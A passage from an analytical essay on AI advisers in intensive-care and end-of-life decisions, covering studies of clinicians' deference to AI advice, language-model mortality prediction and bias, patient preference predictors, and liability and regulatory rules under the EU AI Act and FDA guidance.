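An advisory system could instead start from moral principles. In *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making*, Meier and Hein (2023) describe an algorithm for dilemmas in medical institutions. They began by choosing an ethical framework, which critics can dispute. The Amsterdam weights come with no reasons to dispute, because the method can't explain why doctors thought a criterion relevant, as Thoral and colleagues concede.

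### Tests on decisions about newborns

The method has been used longest for decisions about surgery for necrotising enterocolitis, a disease that destroys the bowel, mainly in very premature babies. Some babies need an operation to survive, but up to half of them die during or soon after it, and many survivors have lasting disabilities. Doctors and parents have to choose between surgery and comfort care.

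Ten Broeke and colleagues first studied 15 specialists at one Dutch hospital. Van Varsseveld, ten Broeke and colleagues then gave 35 invented cases to 62 specialists across the Netherlands (*Surgery or comfort care for neonates with surgical necrotizing enterocolitis*, 2023). The brain scan influenced their recommendations most. Surgeons recommended operating in 62% of cases and specialists in newborn care in 57%. Among the four hospitals with the most participants, the rate of recommending surgery ranged from 53% to 63%.

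*Do Treatment Choices by Artificial Intelligence Correspond to Reality?* (Verhoeven, Mulia and colleagues, 2025) compared the method's predictions with real decisions about 40 babies in Groningen, half of whom had received surgery and half comfort care. It used a local model of 17 Groningen specialists and a national model of all 62. For the babies who had received comfort care, the local model predicted that a median of 46% of specialists would operate, and the national model 68%. Whether a doctor saw a majority for or against surgery for the same baby would therefore typically have depended on which model the doctor consulted.

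The local model matched 85% of the actual decisions and the national one 80%. These figures overstate the models' accuracy, because the researchers chose the cut-offs after seeing the decisions. The national model's cut-off was 89%, so a baby counted as a case for comfort care even if the model predicted that 88% of specialists would operate. For about three-quarters of the babies whose doctors had chosen comfort care, the model predicted that most specialists would operate.

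Groningen's specialists were less inclined to operate than others, which explains some of the gap. But for at least a quarter of these babies, even their own model predicted that a majority would choose surgery. Doctors may choose surgery more readily for a case on a screen than for a baby in front of them. If intensivists behave similarly, the Amsterdam percentages would overstate how many would continue treating a real patient. The percentages could also be too low, since withdrawing treatment from an invented patient has no consequences for the doctor.

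Parents had more influence in practice than in the experiment. At least one model's recommendation differed from the actual decision for nine babies, and for six of them the doctors had done what the parents wanted. In three of those six cases, the parents wanted surgery and both models recommended comfort care. Two of the three babies died after the operation, and the other survived with normal cognitive development at the age of two. Verhoeven and colleagues considered leaving parents' preferences out of future models, partly because most of the babies operated on against a model's recommendation had died. The healthy survivor is a good reason not to trust the models enough to do that, especially since the babies given comfort care could not show whether surgery would have saved them.

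The group planned a prospective study in several Dutch hospitals. It is also extending the choice experiment to parents and to doctors elsewhere in Europe, according to *Neonatal Surgery*, a page from the Groningen hospital UMCG. A model of parents' choices could at least show doctors where those choices differ from their own.

### The case for consistency

The two Amsterdam hospitals first tried the method on COVID-19 admissions. *Behavioural artificial intelligence technology for COVID-19 intensivist triage decisions* (De Metz, Thoral and colleagues, 2021) was based on 1,000 choices collected from 40 doctors. The most important factors included frailty, age, cognitive illness, the patient's own views and the hospital's capacity to admit. The researchers planned to validate the model before using it clinically.

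In Diemel's *Smart software assistant knows what your colleagues would do*, Councyl's co-founder Caspar Chorus says that an intensivist deciding in the middle of the night whether to admit a patient would like to consult colleagues but often can't, and so makes a "very lonely" choice. This is a good argument for using the system for admissions, but a weaker one for decisions to withdraw treatment, which can usually wait until morning, when the doctor can ask colleagues who have examined the patient.

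For decisions to withdraw treatment, Thoral and colleagues rely more on consistency and transparency. Doctors and units differ widely in when they stop treatment, and a patient's life should not depend on who is on duty. Doctors also find it hard to explain moral decisions made partly by intuition, and a choice experiment can reveal their priorities without requiring them to explain their decisions. Hospital databases can't reveal these priorities because they rarely record suffering, values or expected disability.

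The argument for transparency is the better of the two. Thoral and colleagues published their weights, data and code, so anyone can work out how an 85-year-old would fare and can object to the result, as disability groups did when NICE published its frailty cut-off.

Consistency is harder to reconcile with the promise to respect minority views. If 56% of doctors would continue treatment, 35% would try another week and 9% would withdraw, the system can make their decisions more alike only by persuading some of them to change their minds. Otherwise, the patient's treatment still depends on which doctor is on duty. Agreement is also valuable only if the shared decision is good. Thoral and colleagues found no significant difference between their two hospitals, but 36 doctors in one city are too few to show that the wider profession agrees.

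Thoral and colleagues also acknowledge that the cases show a single moment, whereas intensivists reassess a patient repeatedly and learn from the response to treatment. They note that the model leaves out staffing, pressure on beds, religion and earlier conversations with the family. They say it should not replace clinical judgment, and that hospitals in other countries would need to adapt it. They also recommend testing it with the public and patients' groups, because in similar experiments members of the public chose to withdraw treatment more often than doctors and nurses did. Following colleagues' opinions could therefore keep some patients on life support longer than they would want.

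The 2026 paper describes how the team built the system but doesn't report how doctors used it with real patients, so its effect on decisions is unknown. The weights could already be useful away from the bedside. The Amsterdam team discussed the pilot results in staff meetings, and a department could do the same with the final model, asking whether it wants age to count so heavily. Doctors could then change their practice for reasons they had debated, without any patient's treatment depending on the percentage the model gave that day.

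## Experiments on how people take AI advice about life and death

Experiments elsewhere have measured how far doctors follow AI advice, which the Amsterdam team has not yet done. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports one such experiment in a simulated ward at Imperial College London, though the doctors were choosing drug doses, not whether to continue life support.

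### Doctors and drug doses

Thirty-eight intensive care doctors each assessed six patients with sepsis. A mannequin played the patients and a researcher played the nurse. The doctors prescribed the next hour's fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed doses presented as an AI system's recommendations, and the doctors prescribed again. They also said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. The researchers had invented all the recommendations, and each doctor saw four safe ones and two extreme overdoses or underdoses.

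Doctors changed their prescriptions in 46% of cases. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones, so they would have let through about 13 of the 76 unsafe ones. The paper's abstract gives a rejection rate of 92%, but that includes doctors who only asked for a second opinion. A senior colleague would probably have caught the error, though the experiment did not test this.

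Doctors who can recognise bad advice may still be influenced by it. They changed their noradrenaline doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. SOFA counts anything above 0.1 as a high dose. The unsafe recommendations were much further from what doctors had first prescribed, so moving even a small part of the way towards them meant a large change. The fraction of that distance that doctors moved did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. No group of doctors prescribed twice without seeing advice, so some of the changes may have been second thoughts rather than effects of the advice.

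In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's mind about whether to stop the recommendation. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted unsafe advice they had intended to stop. But junior doctors also asked for a second opinion more often than senior ones, in 70% of cases compared with 28%.

In an earlier experiment that did include doctors without advice, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues from the same group gave 86 intensive care doctors written cases on a computer. For each case, a doctor saw either no advice, the doses other doctors had prescribed, an AI suggestion, or an AI suggestion with an explanation. Fluid doses differed from those of doctors without advice by 90 ml an hour when doctors saw the AI suggestion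 alone and by 85 ml an hour when they also saw an explanation.

Seeing colleagues' doses, the condition closest to the Amsterdam system, was associated with a difference of 70 ml. Only the AI effects were statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that doctors listen to a computer more than to colleagues, because the 20 ml gap is small compared with the variation in the results. The measure also ignored whether doses rose or fell, so chance alone would have produced some difference.

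AI advice made the doctors' prescriptions more consistent when the suggested dose was lower than doctors would usually give, but less consistent when it was higher. A doctor's opinion of AI did not predict how closely they followed the advice. Senior doctors rated their likelihood of using such a system at 2.2 out of 5, but neither scepticism nor experience clearly protected doctors from its influence.

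### Explanations that did not help

Developers often propose explanations as a safeguard, because a doctor who can see the reason for a recommendation might notice when it is bad. In the simulated ward, the screen showed four kinds of explanation, including the patient data that had counted most and the predicted effect on the risk of death. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, analysed where 19 of the 38 doctors looked. Their eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones. Nearly all of the extra attention went to the recommendation. The doctors did not look significantly more at the explanations, although 19 people were too few to rule out a difference. Festor and colleagues add that the doctors also did not go back to the patient's chart or monitor to find out what was wrong.

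Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran a larger trial in 2022 and 2023, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose the cause of patients' respiratory failure. The Hospitalist reports that each viewed nine cases and that 226 of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw explanations with the AI's predictions. The explanations were coloured maps of the parts of the chest X-ray that had most influenced the system.

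Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. Jabbour's team also showed them deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. These reduced accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not restore the lost accuracy. Some clinicians accepted the diagnosis even when the explanation map plainly highlighted the patient's bones, where pneumonia cannot occur.

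Intensive care doctors in London stopped most of the bad advice, which recommended doses that specialists had agreed were dangerous. Clinicians in the American trial were misled more easily because the wrong diagnoses they were shown were common ones that could easily have been right. Nagendran and colleagues' 2023 paper cites a similar result for skin problems, where only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice.

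A mistaken prognosis is more like the second kind of error. If a patient has a 20% chance of survival and a system gives 5%, the 5% doesn't look absurd, and specialists disagree by more than that even without a computer. The 83% from the London ward therefore overstates how often doctors would catch a bad survival estimate.

### Moral advice from chatbots

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also give advice on moral questions, and people rate it highly. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared GPT-4's answers to dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column, with the columnist's own. The 187 judges included members of the public, business students, and a panel of scholars and clergy. They found the two sources about equally useful, and 57% preferred the AI's advice when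 they had to choose. People have a reason to follow advice they find useful, even though it may not be right.

Some people say they would not defer to a machine. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of ethical decisions in military settings, many participants doubted a robot adviser's moral understanding. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None mentioned following the robot blindly. But an earlier experiment had shown that what people write about their own independence is poor evidence of it.

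For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT several times, in different words, whether it was right to sacrifice one life to save five. They did this in December 2022, two weeks after its release. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and others against it. The researchers then showed each of 1,851 Americans one of these answers, followed by one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a track where it will kill one. In the second, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path.

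In both versions, people found the sacrifice more acceptable after reading an argument for it and less acceptable after reading one against it. In the bridge version, the advice reversed the majority view. The advice had almost the same effect whether people knew it came from a chatbot or thought it came from a human moral adviser.

Afterwards, 80% said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. Some were surely right, but they can't all have been. The researchers had assigned the advice at random, so the judgments people believed they would have made without it should have been about the same in every group. Instead, those judgments still leaned towards the advice each group had read, because people had come to regard the chatbot's opinion as their own.

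The size of the effect is less certain because the analysis included only the 767 people who could correctly identify both their adviser and its advice. The researchers had planned this restriction, and it makes sense for studying advice that people have absorbed. But people who could not remember the advice were probably less influenced by it, so the average effect on everyone who saw it may have been smaller. In two studies with 1,925 people, Ikeda (2024, *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*) found that ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's, but did not change some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions.

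A newer chatbot might contradict itself less often, but its advice could still change in the next version. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas had become more utilitarian from one version to the next, meaning more supportive of sacrificing one person for several. If a hospital relied on such a model, a software update could change the moral advice it received without anyone at the hospital having decided that it should.

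### Random advice about whether to kill

The chatbot in Krügel's experiment gave arguments, but *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested advice that contained no information. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images, each shown for about two-thirds of a second and marked as containing either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants said whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. The instructions reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and the robot told them it could be wrong.

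| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Correct before hearing the robot | 72% | 65% |
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Reversed the decision about whether to kill when it disagreed | 62% | 67% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

When the robot agreed, people kept their first answer about 98% of the time. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen. People still changed 65% of their identifications when a machine that looked nothing like a person, and gave its opinion only as text, disagreed with them.

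The participants were less foolish than these alarming numbers make them look. The images went by so fast that people were only about 55% confident in their first answers, and in the online experiment they rated the robot as much better at the task than they were. If the robot had been that good, changing their answers would have been reasonable. Those who kept their answers had been more confident to begin with, and people were more willing to give up a wrong answer than a right one. The participants' mistake was to trust the robot's ability without any evidence for it.

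An intensivist has far more information than participants who only glimpsed a photograph. But the participants never found out whether they had been right, so they couldn't learn from experience that the robot's advice was useless. Doctors who withdraw life support on a system's advice usually can't find out either, because the patient dies and no one learns whether continued treatment would have worked.

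### Advice to patients about resuscitation

Researchers have also tested AI advice on people facing the decision themselves. In *Impact of Large Language Model-Generated versus Clinician-Generated Advice on Resuscitation Preferences*, Yu, He and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 189 patients with advanced cancer in an emergency department to read advice from a senior clinician, ChatGPT or DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. They measured how much the patients' scores on a treatment-preference scale changed.

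Both chatbots changed preferences about as much as the clinician did. The average differences were 0.1 and 0.3 points, well within the 1.7 points the researchers had decided to tolerate. Patients were about equally satisfied with all three, although the researchers wrote in the paper's conclusion that satisfaction was higher with the chatbots.

The trial shows that a chatbot can influence very ill patients as much as a clinician can, but it can't show how large that influence was, because every patient received advice. It also treats a change of preference as the goal, so a patient who had thought carefully about resuscitation and kept the same view after reading the advice would have counted against the adviser.

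### How well language models predict death

The harm from deferring to advice depends on how good the advice is. In *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, staff notes from the first day in intensive care of patients with acute kidney failure. In a sample with equal numbers of deaths and survivors, the model correctly predicted 93% of the deaths but also predicted death for 87% of the survivors, so 48% of its death predictions were wrong. In the original group, where 19% of patients died, about 80% of its death predictions would have been wrong.

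The instructions partly explain this. The researchers told the model to answer "yes" if the note suggested that the patient was at risk of dying in hospital, which is true of nearly everyone in intensive care with failing kidneys. They then counted each "yes" as a prediction of death. A doctor who typed a similar question into a chatbot could make the same mistake.

The model was also overconfident when it was wrong. To correct for this, Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues used conformal prediction, which lets a system answer "death", "survival" or "either", and adjusts the answers so that they include the true outcome for a chosen share of patients, here 90%. The answers included the true outcome for 90.4% of patients overall, but for 99.7% of those who died and only 81.1% of those who survived. The method met its target on average, but for nearly one in five survivors, the patients for whom a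 mistake would matter most, the answer still excluded survival.

Other studies found better results. In *Comparing the performance of radiomics, nomograms, machine learning, and large language models* (2026), researchers combined forecasts from language models with data on 599 patients with severe pneumonia. The best combination had an AUC of 0.78 for predicting death within 28 days. The review *Applications of generative artificial intelligence in outcome prediction in intensive care medicine* describes a Swiss study of cardiac arrest patients in which ChatGPT-4 had an AUC of 0.85, versus 0.83 for clinical scores. Withdrawals of life support may have inflated both figures.

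Studies of triage and discharge often treat doctors' decisions as the right answer, so a model could do well on them by repeating the doctors' errors. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (2026) compared seven language models with doctors' urgency ratings for 39,375 emergency patients, and concluded that none agreed closely enough to work unsupervised. Turan, Baydemir and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of two large language models for intensive care unit discharge decisions*, likewise judged ChatGPT and Gemini against intensive care doctors.

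### The same patient in different words

A severity score gives the same result whenever staff enter the same data, but a language model may not. In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) put four hospital decisions without a single correct answer to six models, five times each, and report that recommendations varied both between models and between sessions with the same model. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) cites research in which individuals' own answers about who should receive a donated kidney were also unstable. But a doctor who asks a chatbot once sees a single confident answer and cannot tell that a second attempt might have produced the opposite.

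*Artificial Intolerance* (2026) found that stigmatising language in case descriptions skewed models' decisions, compared with neutral descriptions of the same cases. If a doctor's notes express contempt for a patient, the next doctor to consult a model could therefore get advice that seems independent but reflects that contempt.

*Improving Fairness of Large Language Model-Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting* (2025) found demographic bias in language models' predictions of which intensive care patients would die. Giving the models similar past cases reduced the bias and improved accuracy. The method is promising, but the models may also pick up earlier doctors' pessimism from those cases.

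*Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) found bias in a substantial proportion of GPT-4o's answers about end-of-life care, including answers about pain relief and planning for future treatment. The researchers wrote their questions to expose bias, so ordinary questions would probably have produced less of it.

### Predicting what the patient would want

Researchers have also tried to predict what patients would want when they can't say so themselves. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that most people never write down their wishes, and that those who do often fail to cover the situation that arises. The decision then usually falls to a surrogate. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) reports that surrogates, even close relatives, predict patients'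 choices correctly no more than about 68% of the time.

The idea of using an algorithm instead dates from 2007. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes the formal proposal that Annette Rid and David Wendler made in 2014. They wanted to survey many people about hypothetical illnesses, then predict an unconscious patient's wishes from the answers of people similar in age, religion, education and so on.

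*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first patient preference predictor to use machine learning. It used a survey of 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The best of its three versions was right 70.6% of the time, and all three did better than the participants' own partners.

The predictor did better than partners, but it was still wrong for about three people in ten. Its accuracy is also hard to judge without knowing how many people wanted resuscitation. If 65% did, a program that always answered "yes" would be right 65% of the time without using any information about individuals. The predictor was also designed to match survey answers, which can change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably, so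 a correct prediction of last year's answer could be wrong by the time a patient is on a ventilator.

Hospital records would not be a simple substitute for surveys. Developers writing for a BMJ blog asked whether a resuscitation model should predict the order a patient had, the one they would have wanted, or the one they and their doctor would have agreed on. An order on file may reflect a doctor's habits more than a patient's wishes. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates* adds that Black and Hispanic Americans are less likely than White Americans to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust. A model trained on those orders could predict that a patient wants every possible treatment when the lack of an order reflects mistrust of hospitals.

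Critics also object that a patient's treatment should depend on that patient's values, not on statistics about people of the same age or race. Supporters have responded with the personalised patient preference predictor, or P4, a proposed language model trained on an individual's own messages and other digital records. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) argues that the P4 fails too, because if the records show what the patient wanted, the family and doctors can rely on them directly, and if they don't, the model has nothing relevant to learn from.

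Most people's records are messier than the dilemma suggests. A patient might have mentioned a parent's death, a fear of dependence and a religious doubt in three messages sent years apart, which no relative could find in a week. A program that found those messages and showed them to the family would be useful, and the family could argue about what they meant. If it instead gave them only an estimate, such as a 71% chance that the patient would refuse treatment, they would be expected to defer to it.

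*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) defends predictors on the grounds that surrogates are often wrong and find the responsibility very stressful. Both points are true, but the stress makes deference more likely. A daughter who dreads deciding for her father may welcome a number that seems to represent his wishes, including in the three cases out of ten where it is wrong.

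### From an experiment to the bedside

The percentages in these experiments should not be applied to decisions about life support. A doctor can adjust a dose slightly towards the advice with little risk and change it again an hour later, but withdrawing a ventilator is all or nothing. Doctors in the London simulation changed nearly half of their prescriptions within minutes. SUPPORT's forecasts came without recommendations or any request for an immediate answer, and they had no detectable effect on care.

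The experiments may also understate deference. In London, doctors had to choose a dose before they saw the AI's. A doctor who sees a forecast as soon as the patient's record opens might never form an independent opinion. Long use could also have effects that a single session misses. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had worked with a biased system kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. Those participants were not making decisions about their own patients, but a young intensivist who learned prognosis with a model that overestimated the risk of death could plausibly keep overestimating it without the model.

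A team offers some protection. If 17% of doctors would let an unsafe recommendation through, two doctors judging independently would both miss it only about 3% of the time. But colleagues who have seen the same plausible forecast do not judge it independently, and each may take the other's agreement as confirmation. The simulated nurse changed few minds, but she was arguing for doses that most doctors could see were dangerous.

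Days of observation help if the team uses them to check the forecast against the patient's progress, but less so if everyone interprets that progress in light of the forecast. None of the experiments with doctors lasted long enough to show which happens, and none included a family. Relatives would usually hear the system's estimate from a doctor who had already seen it. If Krügel's results apply to doctors, that doctor might sincerely present the estimate as their own opinion.

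## Rules and proposals for AI advisers in life-support decisions

The law generally treats a doctor's decision as the doctor's own, even if it came from a computer. In a negligence case, the court usually asks whether a competent colleague would have acted in the same way and, if not, whether the difference harmed the patient. Following an algorithm is not automatically a defence, nor is rejecting one automatically negligent, but either can be evidence of what a competent doctor would have done.

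A hospital may share the liability, either as the doctor's employer or for choosing a bad system. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defective product, and a revised EU directive expressly extends this to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license American doctors, also said in 2024 that doctors remain accountable for how they use AI. Under its guidance, a doctor who follows AI advice should be prepared to explain why, and one who departs from it should document the reason.

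Negligence law gives very sick patients little protection against forecasts that are too pessimistic. In many courts, a family suing over a mistaken withdrawal of life support must show that the patient would probably have survived, which means a chance above 50%. Suppose a system gave a patient a 4% chance of survival when the true figure was 20%, and the doctor stopped the ventilator. Even if the family could prove the error, they would usually lose, although some American states award damages for a lost chance.

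### The pressure to agree

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked about 2,000 American adults to judge doctors in written cases. When an AI system had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it had recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice gained no similar advantage. The effect could be different in court, where jurors hear lawyers and expert witnesses, but a cautious doctor would conclude that agreeing with the system is safer.

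Life support probably adds to this pressure. Suppose a system gives a patient a 3% chance of survival. If the doctor agrees and stops the ventilator, the patient dies and the forecast looks right. If the doctor disagrees and the patient dies after three more weeks of treatment, the chart shows that the doctor overrode a warning. Optimistic forecasts create pressure too, because if a doctor stops treatment despite a forecast of 40% survival, the family's lawyer can easily use that forecast as evidence.

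A doctor who disagrees with the system can avoid the problem by leaving no record of the disagreement, either by not opening the system or by opening it and writing nothing. With a system like Amsterdam's, which relies on the doctor's own forecasts, changing one or two entries could make its advice match the doctor's view. A hospital that counted recorded overrides would then find very few and might conclude that its doctors trusted the system. These are predictions based on incentives, and intensive care doctors may behave better.

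The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a related problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

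The comparison fits some doctors better than others. An intensivist with a week to observe a patient and colleagues to consult has real control and can fairly be held to account. A junior doctor alone at night has much less, especially if the hospital chose the system, set its cut-offs and left too few staff to question it.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and override it in any particular situation. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

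An adviser on life support meets the override requirement almost automatically, because a doctor controls the ventilator. Doctors' awareness of automation bias is harder to secure or check. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that because the law focuses on providers, it does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A manufacturer can print a warning, but it can't give a doctor more time or a second colleague on the night shift. The warning may also have little effect, since doctors' opinions of AI did not predict how closely they followed it in the Imperial College experiment with written cases.

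Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The article does not require this for a prediction that a patient will die.

Most AI software that advises doctors on treatment will be classed as high-risk. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that a medical device is in this class if it needs approval from an independent assessor, as most clinical decision-support software does. A fixed equation such as APACHE II's may not count as AI, although a doctor could defer to it just as completely.

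These duties do not yet bind the makers of such systems. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them, and the Council gave final approval in June 2026, EUbusiness reported in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Rules for the Act's separate list of high-risk uses apply from 2 December 2027. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were not ready. By October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

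Triage software could fall under either date. Osborne Clarke notes that the list of high-risk uses includes the triage of emergency patients. But *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that, under the draft, a triage system may also be a medical device, in which case it can be high-risk by the product route.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments only postponed the problem. Health Action International had the opposite worry when members of the European Parliament proposed, during the negotiations, moving medical devices out of the Act's direct requirements. In *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), it objected that such devices would keep the high-risk label without meaningful high-risk duties. The final text kept medical devices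 under the direct requirements.

That may not last, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed revising the device laws so that they, not the AI Act, would be the main rules for medical AI. MedTech Europe, which represents manufacturers, calls the revision critical to resolving concerns that the Omnibus left open. The Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. The same day, the TÜV-Verband, a German association whose members are paid to test products, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Depending on the outcome, Article 14 may never apply directly to a system that predicts deaths in intensive care.

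### American rules on decision support

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law excludes some software that advises health professionals. The FDA explained how it interprets the exclusion in non-binding guidance of 29 January 2026, which replaced a version issued three weeks earlier and which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces. To escape regulation, software must meet four conditions:

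- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a continuous heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports a professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

The last condition is in effect a rule against deference, but it concerns the manufacturer's intent, and doctors may rely on a system more than the manufacturer intended. It also depends on doctors checking advice when they can see the basis for it, which those in the London simulation mostly did not do.

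The FDA is strictest about urgent decisions. Its guidance is lenient toward some software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk, but the same software remains a regulated device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The National Law Review reports that the guidance is also lenient toward an example of software that estimates longer-term mortality after a lung transplant. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still has not defined "time-critical".

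Urgency is a poor measure of how dangerous an AI adviser could be in life-support decisions. Doctors usually have days to decide whether to withdraw a ventilator, so the decision might not count as time-critical, but nobody can reverse it afterwards. A six-month survival forecast could therefore go unreviewed even if a hospital used it mainly to decide when to stop treatment. That would also depend on the other conditions and on how the manufacturer described the forecast's purpose.

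### What the WHO and critical care societies advise

The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI for health says that people should remain in control of medical decisions. The WHO's guidance on large multimodal models, first published in 2024, warns about automation bias. In November 2025, the WHO's European office reported that fewer than one in ten countries in the region had liability standards for AI in health care, so courts in most of those countries would have to apply general law.

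*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* (Cecconi, Greco and colleagues, 2025), a consensus of 22 specialists, lists human-centred use and clinician training among its priorities. These priorities are sensible but too general to help a doctor who disagrees with a forecast.

An older statement, from 2015, is more useful. In it, five American and European societies, including the main intensive care societies on both continents, advised doctors to call a treatment futile only if it cannot achieve its physiological aim. They called other disputed treatments "potentially inappropriate" and recommended a fair process for resolving disagreements with families, including a second opinion and review by a hospital committee. A ventilator that keeps a patient's blood oxygenated achieves its aim, however poor the patient's chances, so no survival forecast could make it futile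 by this definition. A doctor who wanted to stop it against the family's wishes would have to go through the process.

### A prognosis without a recommendation

None of these rules settles what an adviser should display or when. One common proposal is to show a forecast without a recommendation, so that doctors and families must still decide what to do.

SUPPORT provides the best evidence that giving doctors forecasts rather than recommendations prevents blind obedience, since its forecasts had no detectable effect on treatment. That result is also the main objection to the approach, because a forecast doesn't help anyone if it changes nothing. An extreme forecast may also act as a recommendation. Neurologists and neurosurgeons who saw a 0% chance of independence leaned towards less treatment, although the score did not advise it. The FDA's guidance also gives little weight to the distinction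 between forecasts and recommendations, since it lists the prediction of cardiovascular risk among its examples of software that gives a single recommendation.

Leaving out the recommendation is still worthwhile. A doctor who reads "12% chance of survival" has to give the family a further reason for stopping, but may feel that "withdraw" is reason enough.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A system could hide its forecast until the doctor has recorded their own. The doctor would then have an independent opinion to compare with the system's, and the hospital could measure how often doctors changed their minds after seeing the system's forecast and in which direction, something SUPPORT did not measure.

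*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several ways of making people think before accepting AI advice, including asking for their own answer first. Together, these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants liked them least. The participants were judging the nutritional content of meals, so the results may not carry over to intensive care. Doctors in the London simulation had to choose a dose first, and they still let through about one in six unsafe recommendations.

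Doctors may become attached to the predictions they have written down. If a doctor records that a patient will die and the system correctly gives a 30% chance of survival, the doctor may defend the prediction when they should abandon it. A hospital could reduce this risk by asking doctors for a percentage, which is easier to revise than a yes or no, and by sending large disagreements between doctor and system to a colleague who has seen neither estimate.

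### Showing uncertainty and declining to answer

A single percentage can hide how little is known about a particular kind of patient. Elmer and colleagues suggested showing a range based on the most optimistic and most pessimistic experts. A system could also give no forecast when it has too little evidence.

The best evidence for declining comes from cardiac arrest. In Lagebrant and colleagues' study, requiring two warning signs seems to have made firm predictions reliable.

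But doctors in that study also withdrew life support from many patients who did not meet the requirement, so patients without a firm prediction do not necessarily stay on treatment. A system that sometimes gives no prediction needs a rule for what happens next, such as continuing treatment until a set date and then repeating the tests. Waiting would use more intensive care, and some families would watch a relative take longer to die.

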